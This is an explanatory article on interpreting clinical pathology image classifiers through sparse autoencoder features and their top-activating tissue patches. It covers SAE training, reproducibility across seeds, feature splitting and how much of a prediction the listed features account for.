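# Explaining clinical image classifiers by their top-weighted sparse features and the patches that activate them most

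## What the explanation consists of and what it claims

A clinical image classifier uses a medical image to predict a diagnosis or an outcome, such as whether a cancer will return within five years of surgery. In pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, developers now often build such a classifier on a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on many unlabelled images, whose outputs other people reuse for their own tasks. Those outputs support good predictions, but nobody can interpret them, because for each image the network returns several hundred to two thousand numbers without saying what any of them represents.

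A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make the model more readable. It is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each list as a longer one in which few entries are active. To explain a linear classifier trained on the longer lists, its builders report the entries with the largest weights and show the pieces of tissue that activate each one most. A pathologist who sees nine pictures full of immune cells next to a large positive weight will probably conclude that the model predicts relapse from immune cells. That may be right, but the weight and the pictures are not enough to establish it.

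### From a stained slide to a panel of images

A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and scans it. The stains turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The scan is too large for a network to process at once, so software divides it into small squares called patches, which the foundation model processes one at a time. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) used over 120 million patches from more than 11,000 slides, or roughly ten thousand per slide. Some studies instead use tissue microarray spots, which are small round cores of tissue that a laboratory mounts in large numbers on a single slide. Software divides each spot into patches in the same way.

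For each patch, the foundation model outputs an embedding, a vector of numbers called "dense" because nearly all of them are nonzero. Developers have trained some of these models on more than a million H&E slides, according to the review *Emerging AI approaches for cancer spatial omics*, and the embeddings serve as input for disease classification, cell segmentation and outcome prediction.

Next comes the SAE. Write $z$ for the embedding of one patch. In a standard design, which Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, applied to prostate cancer relapse, an encoder turns $z$ into a longer vector $h$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat z$ of the embedding from it:

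$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d\,h + b_d$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $h_j$ is a sparse feature, and the value it takes on a given patch is its activation, zero or above. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is the feature's direction in embedding space, so the right-hand formula describes the rebuilt embedding as a fixed offset plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activation,

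$$\|\hat z - z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes more activations to zero. (Other designs keep a set number of the largest activations and drop the rest.) No diagnosis or outcome enters this step. The SAE learns whatever helps to rebuild embeddings, and that can include the tint of the stain or the make of the scanner along with the tissue.

Outcomes belong to patients, whereas activations belong to patches. Pooling bridges the two by combining the patch activations into one value per spot, slide or patient. With $P$ patches, mean pooling gives

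$$\bar h_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} h_{pj},$$

and some models take the maximum instead. The linear classifier multiplies each pooled feature by a weight $w_j$ and adds everything up:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j\,\bar h_j$$

The sum $s$ is the logit, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it to a probability. Pooled activations are never negative, so a stronger activation raises the predicted risk if the feature's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

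A feature's weight describes the model as a whole. For one patient, the feature's contribution is more useful. This is the weight times the activation, with the activation usually measured from the cohort average. Measured this way, a feature whose activation equals the average contributes nothing, however large its weight. Suppose a feature has weight 2, its average pooled activation in the cohort is 0.2, and this patient's is 0.5. The feature adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the patient's logit compared with an average patient, which multiplies the predicted odds of relapse by about 1.8.

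The explanation takes two more steps. Its builders first sort the features by weight and keep the first few from each end. Then, for each feature they kept, they sort the patches in a chosen collection of images by activation and print the top-activating patches. Sometimes they print whole tissue spots, sorted by their mean activation.

The classifier computes its probability from a weighted sum of the sparse features, so this part of the explanation is exact, unlike methods that approximate a complicated model after the fact. The formula doesn't give the meaning of each feature, which the reader has to infer from the patches shown. Under mean pooling, the classifier uses each feature's average activation over all patches, while the panel shows only the patches with the highest activations. A feature with activation 4 on one patch in twenty and a feature with activation 1 on one patch in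 five, both zero elsewhere, have the same pooled value of 0.2, so the classifier cannot distinguish the two patterns.

### Why rewrite the embedding at all

A linear classifier can take the dense embedding as input. Its logit has the same form, with pooled embedding entries in place of pooled features. One could also list its top weights and show the top patches for each entry.

But single entries of an embedding rarely stand for one thing. Kim and colleagues describe vectors of about 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions in which one dimension encodes several visual concepts. Such a dimension is called polysemantic, while a feature that responds to one recognisable thing is called monosemantic. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) starts from the same observation and calls embedding dimensions very polysemantic. A common explanation is that a network has more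 patterns to record than it has dimensions, so it stores each pattern as a direction that runs across many dimensions. The axes are also suspect for a geometric reason, because rotating the embedding space and the weights together changes what each entry measures but leaves every prediction the same. The classifier's accuracy is therefore no evidence that one set of axes is more meaningful than another.

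A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find better axes. It has many more features than the embedding has dimensions, but only a few can be active on any patch. *SCALE* (2026), a method for explaining slide-level predictions, uses 12,288 features for an embedding with 1,536 dimensions. If each patch of tissue combines a few recognisable ingredients from a long list, then the best way to reconstruct its embedding from a few features should be to give each ingredient its own feature.

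Kim and colleagues could explain over 80% of the variance of their embeddings with 30 active features per patch, and the outputs of various prediction models hardly changed when they replaced the original embeddings with the reconstructed ones. In radiology, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional CT and MRI images and recovered up to 87.8% of downstream performance from only 10 features. These results show that a few features can keep most of the information, but they don't measure whether a human can understand those features.

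Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, come closer to readability with a different method. They explain slide classifiers using a bank of concepts described in words, which a vision–language model links to images, and they check the explanations against known morphology. Explanations spread over all the concepts did no better than a random baseline, but those restricted to a few concepts recovered a substantial part of what pathologists already know. So sparsity can help an explanation, at least where the concepts have names from the start. SAE features start without names, and *SCALE* rightly treats each one only as a "candidate morphological concept".

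### Where the practice comes from

Characterising a unit by what excites it most is an older practice than artificial networks of this kind. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, traces the practice to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular angle.

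Computer vision researchers adopted the method in 2013. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes nearly the same procedure that pathologists encounter today: pick one unit, compute its activation on about 10 million image regions that the network had not trained on, sort them, remove overlapping near-duplicates, and display the top regions. The stated aim was to let the unit "speak for itself". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) added a step that many later panels lack. It sets all other activations in a layer to zero and projects the remaining one back onto the pixels to show which part of the image caused it. Without such a step, a viewer who sees a patch containing a gland, a vessel and some immune cells has to guess which of them activated the unit.

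*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most activated single units of a network trained on handwritten digits with those that most activated random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. In both cases, the images in each set shared recognisable properties. We should therefore expect almost any direction in a good representation to yield a coherent set of images, so coherence alone does not show that a direction is special. The 2019 survey adds that the collection may lack the images that would reveal what else a unit responds to.

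Pathology researchers used sparse features before SAEs. *Sparse coding of pathology slides compared to transfer learning* describes a dictionary learned directly from unlabelled slide images, without a foundation model, which supported better classification than features taken from a network trained on natural images. SAEs came to medical imaging from research on language models. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) recount that research in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*: SAEs recovered interpretable features from small language models and then from large ones, and changing a feature could alter a model's behaviour in line with its interpretation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues have since raised doubts in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, pointing out that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so there is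 little evidence that the interpretations are valid. Interpretations are somewhat easier to check in pathology, because one can count the cells in a patch.

### The first pathology study

Counting cells is what Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, did when they brought the method to pathology. The team, from the company PathAI, took a pathology foundation model whose encoder is a ViT-Small, a compact kind of image network, and trained an SAE on its embeddings. Single dimensions of the original embedding turned out to be polysemantic. Among the sparse features they found some whose activation rose and fell with the number of plasma cells in the patch, and others that followed the number of lymphocytes. (Both are immune cells; plasma cells make antibodies.)

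As a control, they also tested a network trained on natural images with similar self-supervised methods. It did not yield such features, which suggests that the cell-related features come from pretraining on tissue and that an SAE would not extract them from just any competent vision model. By December 2024 the paper had been retitled *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) and also reported that biologically relevant features emerged on a dataset from outside the original domain. The team also found that later layers of the foundation model were more robust to non-biological factors such as scanner type.

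The correlation with cell counts is much better evidence than a row of top patches, because it also draws on patches where the feature is weak or inactive. But plasma cells and lymphocytes gather in the same inflamed tissue, so a feature that responds to inflammation in general would also correlate with both counts. In the abstract of the 2025 workshop version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, the team calls the features monosemantic but concedes a few lines later that complete monosemanticity needs more work. They presented the first version as a preliminary investigation, and in all versions they leave the clinical use of the features to later research. The cell-count result provides no evidence about how a classifier uses such a feature to predict a patient's outcome.

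### Four claims in one panel

An explanation might show nine patches dense with lymphocytes under a heading that gives the feature a large positive weight for relapse. A viewer could conclude that the feature responds to lymphocytes, that the classifier gives the feature a large weight, that the prediction depends on lymphocytes, and that lymphocytes are relevant to the disease. Any of these conclusions can be true while others are false.

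A feature's weight is the easiest part of the explanation to establish, because anyone with the fitted model can read it directly and the image patches don't affect it. But the weight describes only that model, and a second model trained on the same patients may distribute its weights differently.

That the feature responds to lymphocytes is a statement about all patches, including those with a middling activation and those with plenty of lymphocytes and no activation at all. Nine pictures from the extreme top sample this badly. Kim and colleagues, who examined top-activating patches with pathologists, found coherent tissue patterns in some cases but judged such examples often insufficient in complex tissue. Counts or expert annotations do better. Zafeiriou and colleagues used outlines drawn by pathologists to tie a set of SAE features to cribriform glands, sieve-like structures that go with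 worse outcomes in prostate cancer, and then tried the set on biopsies from another hospital. It picked out the patches with cribriform glands with an AUROC of 0.849. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.)

Testing whether a prediction depends on a feature requires an intervention, usually ablation, in which the feature is set to zero. Zafeiriou and colleagues ablated the features they had named for each of the three grades of tumour pattern, and between 49% and 98% of the corresponding predictions disappeared, more than after any of 20 random removals of equally many, equally active features. They had to measure this effect experimentally because their grading network is non-linear. In a linear classifier, the effect can be calculated directly, because removing feature $j$ lowers the logit by exactly $w_j\,\bar h_j$.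 But this calculation applies to the feature, and extends to lymphocytes only to the extent that the two occur together. It also doesn't show whether the model, if retrained without the feature, would find the same information elsewhere.

Studying the classifier cannot show whether lymphocytes bear on the disease in patients. A feature that responds only to tissue folds may carry a large weight and drive the predictions because one hospital both folded more of its sections and treated sicker patients. That is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. A pattern can also matter a great deal to patients and play no part in the model. Kim and colleagues report that their method identified hobnailing, in which epithelial cells bulge from a surface, as a previously unrecognised biomarker of *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer. This claim about tumours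 needs support from outside the model. For example, pathologists could score slides from patients at other hospitals for hobnailing without knowing the mutation status. Lazard and colleagues present their results more modestly, as hypotheses for experts to validate.

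## Learning sparse features and checking that they are reproducible

An explanation can only include patterns for which the SAE has a feature. The SAE's full set of features, called its dictionary, depends on how it was trained. The same foundation model and the same patients yield a different dictionary if the number of features, the method of enforcing sparsity, or even the random starting values change.

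### Which embeddings to train on

Training pushes an SAE to learn features only for what varies in its training images. Witte and colleagues reduced their images from 40× to 5× magnification, then trained their SAE on embeddings from H0-mini, a small pathology foundation model that returns 768 numbers per patch. At 5×, glands and their arrangement remain visible but most of the detail inside cell nuclei disappears, so we shouldn't expect features for that detail. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* used 20×, where a patch covers only 120 micrometres of tissue. Features from that SAE can represent individual cell types but not the structure of a large gland.

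Witte and colleagues trained their SAE on images of the same tissue from two scanners. This encourages the SAE to learn features that encode the scanner, which the team wanted to find and remove. Training on images from one scanner doesn't encourage such features, so the SAE has to encode images from a second scanner with features it learned for something else.

Zafeiriou and colleagues trained their SAE on prostate biopsies from a single cohort and then applied it to other cohorts and to three scanners. The average number of active features stayed between 46.7 and 51.9, close to the target of 48, and the reconstruction error stayed in a similar range. On tumour tissue, however, the features that the team had named accounted for 38% to 45% of the total activation everywhere except on scans from a Hamamatsu scanner, where they accounted for 31%. The reconstruction error for that scanner was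 unremarkable, so the usual fit statistics can look normal while the mix of active features shifts. It is therefore worth tracking the features in the explanation separately on each scanner.

### How many features

Developers usually set the dictionary's size as a multiple of the embedding's length. Witte and colleagues used a factor of 5, which gives 3,840 features. The BioScoring benchmark used a factor of 8 for every foundation model it compared, so its dictionaries range from 6,144 to 20,480 features. Factors of 32 are common in language models.

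There is no single correct dictionary size, and the choice affects which features the SAE learns. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a language-model feature for a type of encoded text that became three features in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits. A lymphocyte feature might split into separate features for lymphocytes between the glands, among tumour cells and at the edge of the tissue.

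Feature splitting changes the list that a pathologist sees. Suppose the small dictionary has one lymphocyte feature with weight $w$ and pooled activation 0.6, and the larger dictionary has three, with pooled activations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Giving all three the weight $w$ produces the same logit as before, but the pattern now takes up three rows of the list, and each feature contributes less. If training penalises squared weights, as it often does, the penalty for the pattern also rises from $w^2$ to $3w^2$. Training will then tend to shrink the three weights, and lymphocytes may drop out of the top ten although the model uses them about as much as before. *Glyph* (2026), which trains SAEs with 8,192 features on embeddings of clinical data, warns that one standard design tends to produce only fine-grained features and miss broader concepts.

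Larger dictionaries can also merge patterns. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and represent the blue square with a single feature, which training rewards because it is sparser. In pathology, a larger SAE might similarly learn a feature for cribriform glands on pale-stained slides. Such a feature mixes the disease with one laboratory's staining practice, and ablating it would remove both.

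Some features of a larger SAE are new, capturing information that a smaller SAE misses. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the language model GPT-2 and found that adding certain features from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error. They conclude that SAEs do not find a canonical set of features (one that is unique, complete and indivisible), and they advise trying several sizes to find one that suits the task. Their experiments used text, but the argument that sparsity rewards combinations should also apply to tissue.

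The BioScoring benchmark addresses splitting by clustering features whose directions nearly coincide and treating each cluster as one unit, with 3,000 clusters for every foundation model. Its developers did this because a model with more features has more chances of matching a cell type by luck. Anyone who searches thousands of features for one that resembles a known pattern runs the same risk of a chance match. An explanation can use the same method by putting near-parallel features in one row and adding up their contributions.

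### Enforcing sparsity

The standard design uses an L1 penalty on total activation. Witte and colleagues chose its weight, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, from five powers of ten by a search on validation patients. An L1 penalty does not limit the number of active features, so that number can become large. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained L1 SAEs on networks for ordinary photographs and found averages between 76 and 552 active features per patch, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary; 552 is too many for a person to describe a patch with. The penalty also lowers the activations of the features that remain active.

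TopK fixes the number of active features on each patch by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The lymphocyte feature can be zero on a patch that contains lymphocytes because $k$ other features had larger activations there, so a zero activation under TopK is weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ patches, rather than the $k$ largest in each patch. A patch of plain fat may therefore use ten features while a complicated patch uses a hundred. The BioScoring benchmark used this design with an average of 64 features per patch.

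$k$ seems to matter more for reconstruction than dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which studies a model of clinical event sequences rather than images, varied both and found that expansion factors above 4 hardly improved the explained variance. If pathology embeddings behave similarly, a very large dictionary will split features further with little improvement in reconstruction.

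Training can also leave dead features, which are never active. The BioScoring benchmark reduces their number with an additional loss that trains features inactive for 10 million samples to reconstruct what the other features missed. A dead feature doesn't affect any prediction, but it can still cause a small mistake in the explanation. Gradient descent changes its weight only through a penalty on weights, so the weight mostly reflects its random starting value. Builders should therefore exclude features that are inactive on the clinical cohort before sorting by weight, even if those features were active in the images used for SAE training.

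Nearly dead features deserve more suspicion. If a feature is active on only a dozen patches, its weight depends on a few patients, and all nine patches in its panel may come from the same slide.

### Splitting by patient

The prostate collection of Witte and colleagues has 69,251 tissue microarray spots from 17,700 patients, about four per patient. If spots from one patient are in both the training and the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the patient. The team therefore split the data by patient, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and kept the same assignment for every version of the scans. They also kept the test patients out of SAE training. *Glyph* likewise trains the SAE on the training set only and then freezes it.

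The BioScoring benchmark included the 27 tissue sections on which it scores the models among the 99 slides used for SAE training. This is reasonable for a benchmark that tests what a foundation model represents, but a clinical study shouldn't train the SAE on its test slides. The SAE isn't trained on outcomes, so it can't memorise who relapsed, but it can devote features to peculiarities of the test slides. It will then reconstruct those slides better than the slides of future patients.

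### What good reconstruction proves

The first check that most builders report is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\hat z\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\mathbb{E}[z]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the SAE does no better than the average embedding. A low value is bad news, because the sparse classifier can't use information that the SAE has dropped. A high value is less reassuring than it looks. It gives most weight to whatever varies most between patches, which need not be what predicts relapse, and it doesn't show that the features are the right ones.

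Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the second point on synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely, as in real networks. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If the same holds in pathology, an SAE would easily find stroma and ordinary glands and would be most likely to miss rare patterns, some of which matter a great deal to a patient.

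The same team also compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions on two language models. The first kept the feature directions at their random starting values. The second let them move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The third froze the encoder instead. The best partly random version on each test scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

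The experiment undermines the inference that a dictionary with a good score is correct, but it doesn't show that training is useless. With fully random directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to below 0.6, and the trained SAEs were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on the other two numerical tests. The "soft-frozen" version, which limits how far directions can move, also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start. Korznikov and colleagues present the experiment as a criticism of the evaluation methods and leave the prospects of SAEs open.

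The comparison between trained and random SAEs has been partly repeated on images, though not medical ones. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, by looking at the pictures that activated each feature. Some trained features were clearer, but many others remained ambiguous. In Li's experiments, SAEs with random directions explained roughly 81% to 89% of the variance, compared with 90% to 95% for trained ones, but needed two to five times as many active features. An explained variance of 80% on pathology embeddings should therefore be reported alongside the value for an SAE trained with frozen random directions and the same number of active features.

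### Other seeds give other features

A seed is the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. If an SAE uncovered features that exist in the foundation model, a second run with another seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models, training with the same data in the same order. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the second run. For a smaller SAE on a smaller model, 42% did, and after nine runs about 35% of the features in one run had not appeared in any other.

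A feature that is easy to describe may not recur in another run. One feature without a counterpart responded to definite articles in legal and formal text, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with smaller dictionaries, fewer active features and longer training, and more with L1 penalties than with TopK. By that standard, the SAE of Witte and colleagues, with an L1 penalty and 3,840 features, has favourable settings, but checking whether it is stable would require more runs.

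In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, much higher than the 30% for Llama, but the dictionary was an eighth of the size and the matching rule was more lenient. They compared only the decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree.

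The unstable features were active on 0.18% of the text positions on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction far less, even when the team deleted four times as many. Together they lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of the embedding space in every run, so the SAE seems to find that region each time but divide it differently. If so, an unstable feature can reflect real structure that could be divided equally well in other ways.

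Li's results on photographs make that reading less reassuring. He removed a feature from the embeddings at one layer, separately removed its match from another run, and compared how the network's final output changed. The second change nearly reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting. For features with only a weak match, he also tried weighted combinations of all the features in the other SAE, which should have worked if the other run had only divided the same region differently. This worked for at most 11 pairs in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. Two dictionaries can therefore cover the same region with features that are active on different patches.

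Medical evidence on whether individual features are reproducible comes mostly from data other than images. The study of clinical event sequences found that 21% of features recurred across three seeds. It concluded that individual features are statistical properties of the learned representation and shouldn't serve as robust biomarkers. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a better result for a model of mortality in intensive care. In that model, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three defining clinical variables, against 1.2% for random matches. In pathology, the BioScoring benchmark trained five SAEs per foundation model and found that its ranking of the models was stable. The ranking is useful for choosing a foundation model, but an average over 52 cell types can stay constant while the features behind it change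 from run to run.

### Matching features across runs

An SAE is small, so repeating its training takes little compute compared with training the foundation model. The following procedure uses the rules of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov et al., and adds two steps that a clinical classifier needs.

1. Train a base SAE and at least four others, preferably ten, on the same patches with the same settings and different seeds. Decide which one is the base before looking at any pictures.
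2. Drop the dead features and scale each feature's direction to length one. For every base feature $i$ and every feature $j$ of another run, compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j$.
3. For each base feature, take the partner with the highest cosine. Some teams use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature a different partner and maximises the average cosine. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained almost the same matches with both methods.
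4. Count the feature as found in that run if the cosine is at least 0.7. If it turns up in $X_i$ of $N$ other runs, its recurrence rate is $\hat p_i = X_i / N$.
5. Correlate the pooled activations of the two partners across patients who took no part in training.
6. Refit the classifier on the features of each run and record the partner's weight and rank.

The 0.7 threshold in step 4 is a convention. It is far above what chance would give, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, but it still allows matched features to be 46 degrees apart. Using more runs gives a more precise estimate of how often a feature recurs. A feature that appears in all of four other runs could still have a true recurrence rate of only about 50%, while appearing in all of ten makes a rate below 74% unlikely.

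Step 5 is necessary because the linear classifier uses only the activations, and the feature's direction plays no part in its formula. Li gives an expression for how much two matched features differ in what they add to the embeddings, relative to the size of the first:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the activations over all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths, almost identical directions ($c = 0.96$) and moderately similar activations ($\rho = 0.7$), the value is 0.66, well above the maximum of 0.25 that Li allows for a match. In his densest SAEs, 208 of 512 pairs with strong matches in both encoder and decoder still had different effects on the output.

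The classifier can also vary, which step 6 covers. The time-series study kept the dictionary fixed and retrained only the part that selects features for the prediction. The rankings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.87). Builders should do the same for their classifier, so that if the list changes, they know which stage caused it.

A single training run may eventually be enough to screen features for reproducibility. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from one run to predict whether a feature will recur in others, with an AUROC of 0.869. Activation frequency alone gives only 0.610. Until somebody validates such a predictor on pathology embeddings, the extra runs are the safer option.

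### When a top-ranked feature does not recur

Suppose the feature with the third-largest weight appears in only one of ten other runs. The other runs may still represent the same pattern in another form. This can be checked by predicting the feature's activation from the features of another run and testing the prediction on patches from new patients. If two or three features together predict it well, that run's dictionary has split the pattern, and the explanation should show them as one group. Li's failed combinations suggest that such predictions will often fail.

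A feature that fails the reproducibility check should stay in the list, because the fitted model uses it and it contributes to a patient's logit just as other features do. Leaving it out would misrepresent the model. But the list should give the feature's recurrence rate, and nobody should present the patches that activate it most as a finding about tumours or about the foundation model.

If several of the top features fail the reproducibility check, the SAE needs changing. The first things to try are a smaller dictionary, fewer active features or longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most, and recovered nearly all of the original explained variance after brief further training.

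Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the SAE's weights. On a small language model, the share of live features common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, and a similar penalty raised it to 22.5% on images of handwritten digits. However, the penalty left about 90% of the language model's features dead, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. After any such change, the builders have to refit the classifier and check that its AUROC has not dropped.

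Recurrence across runs shows that a feature doesn't depend on one particular random initialization, but not that it has anything to do with the disease. A feature for stain tint, for example, will probably appear in every run, because tint varies strongly between slides.

### Whether the sparse code is worth having

The effort of learning sparse features would be easier to justify if they also improved predictions. They might help when data are poor, because a classifier that chooses only among meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks with language models, comparing classifiers on SAE features with five standard methods on the original embeddings. They included conditions where examples were few, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong, or test data differed from the training data. Clinical studies often face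 all four problems, because relapses are few, incomplete follow-up can make labels wrong, and a new hospital may use a different scanner.

To keep the comparison fair, the study tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a practitioner's set of methods improves the result when the practitioner picks the best method on validation data. With plentiful data, the SAE classifier was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced either. For wrong labels and shifted test data, where validation data are unreliable for choosing a method, the study compared an SAE classifier directly with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE classifier did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted data.

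The one advantage of the SAE features in these experiments was that they let people read and edit the classifier. The team had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the shifted datasets, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. But the team reproduced several other apparent benefits, such as finding spurious cues and faulty datasets, with simple methods that need no SAE.

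Readability should be the reason for using a sparse clinical classifier, and its builders should measure how much performance they lose by using one. In the radiology study of Wesp and colleagues, keeping only ten features reduced downstream performance by at least 12%. Builders can measure the loss by fitting the same linear classifier to the pooled dense embeddings, with the same patients in each split, and reporting both AUROCs with their uncertainty. If the dense classifier is clearly better, the embeddings contain predictive information that the sparse features lack and that no list of those features can explain.

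## Ranking the features and measuring how much of the prediction the list covers

Sparse features can help explain both a sparse classifier and a dense one fitted to the same patients. They account for the whole logit of the sparse classifier but only part of the logit of the dense one. In both cases, the published list includes only a few of the thousands of features, so readers need to know how the builders ranked the features and how much of the prediction the listed ones account for.

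### Fitted weights and implied weights

A classifier trained on pooled sparse features has one fitted weight per feature, and the features' contributions add up exactly to the difference between a patient's logit and that of an average patient:

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(\bar h_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the cohort average of feature $j$. Witte and colleagues built their relapse classifier this way.

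Often, though, the classifier already exists and takes embeddings as input, and its builders may not want to replace a model they have validated. They can still express its logit through sparse features by writing each embedding as the part that the SAE reconstructs plus the part that it misses:

$$z = b_d + \sum_j h_j\,d_j + e$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $e$ is the reconstruction error. (*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) decomposes reconstructed pathology embeddings in the same way, without the error term.) Let $\theta$ be the dense classifier's weight vector. Under mean pooling, its logit is $b + \theta\cdot\bar z$, and substituting the first formula gives

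$$s = (b + \theta\cdot b_d) + \sum_j (\theta\cdot d_j)\,\bar h_j + \theta\cdot\bar e.$$

The bracket is the same for every patient. The product $\theta\cdot d_j$ is the feature's implied weight, which acts like a fitted weight even though the classifier never received the feature as an input. The last term is the remainder that the features don't account for. The derivation relies on averaging the embeddings across patches. If the classifier instead takes the maximum of each embedding entry, different entries can come from different patches, and the pooled embedding is no longer a sum of pooled activations.

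*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of faces. It names each feature after the word whose embedding is most similar to the feature's direction, then lists the seven features with the largest implied weights. Its derivation replaces the leftover with an "approximately equal" sign. That may be enough for hair colour, but the leftover is worth measuring in a clinical model.

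The leftover can be large even if the SAE reconstructs embeddings well, because explained variance covers all directions of the embedding space while the classifier uses only one. With 90% explained variance, most of what varies along the classifier's direction could still be in the missing 10%, leaving the features to account for little of the logit. Builders can check this by computing $\theta\cdot\bar e$ for each held-out patient and comparing its variance with that of the full logit. Pooling partly cancels errors that point in different directions on different patches, but not errors that recur on every patch of a slide.

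The leftover may contain more than noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that a linear function of the original vector can predict part of the SAE's error. It proposes that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not yet learned, which would also explain why the predictable part is smaller for larger dictionaries. In pathology, the leftover might therefore include a rare tissue pattern.

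Removing the leftover also tests its effect on accuracy. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) inserted an SAE with 16,384 features at the last layer of a mammography network and passed only its reconstruction to the final classifier. The AUROC for masses and for suspicious calcifications fell by less than 2%. The leftover hardly affected how well the model ranked patients overall, though it could still be large for some individuals.

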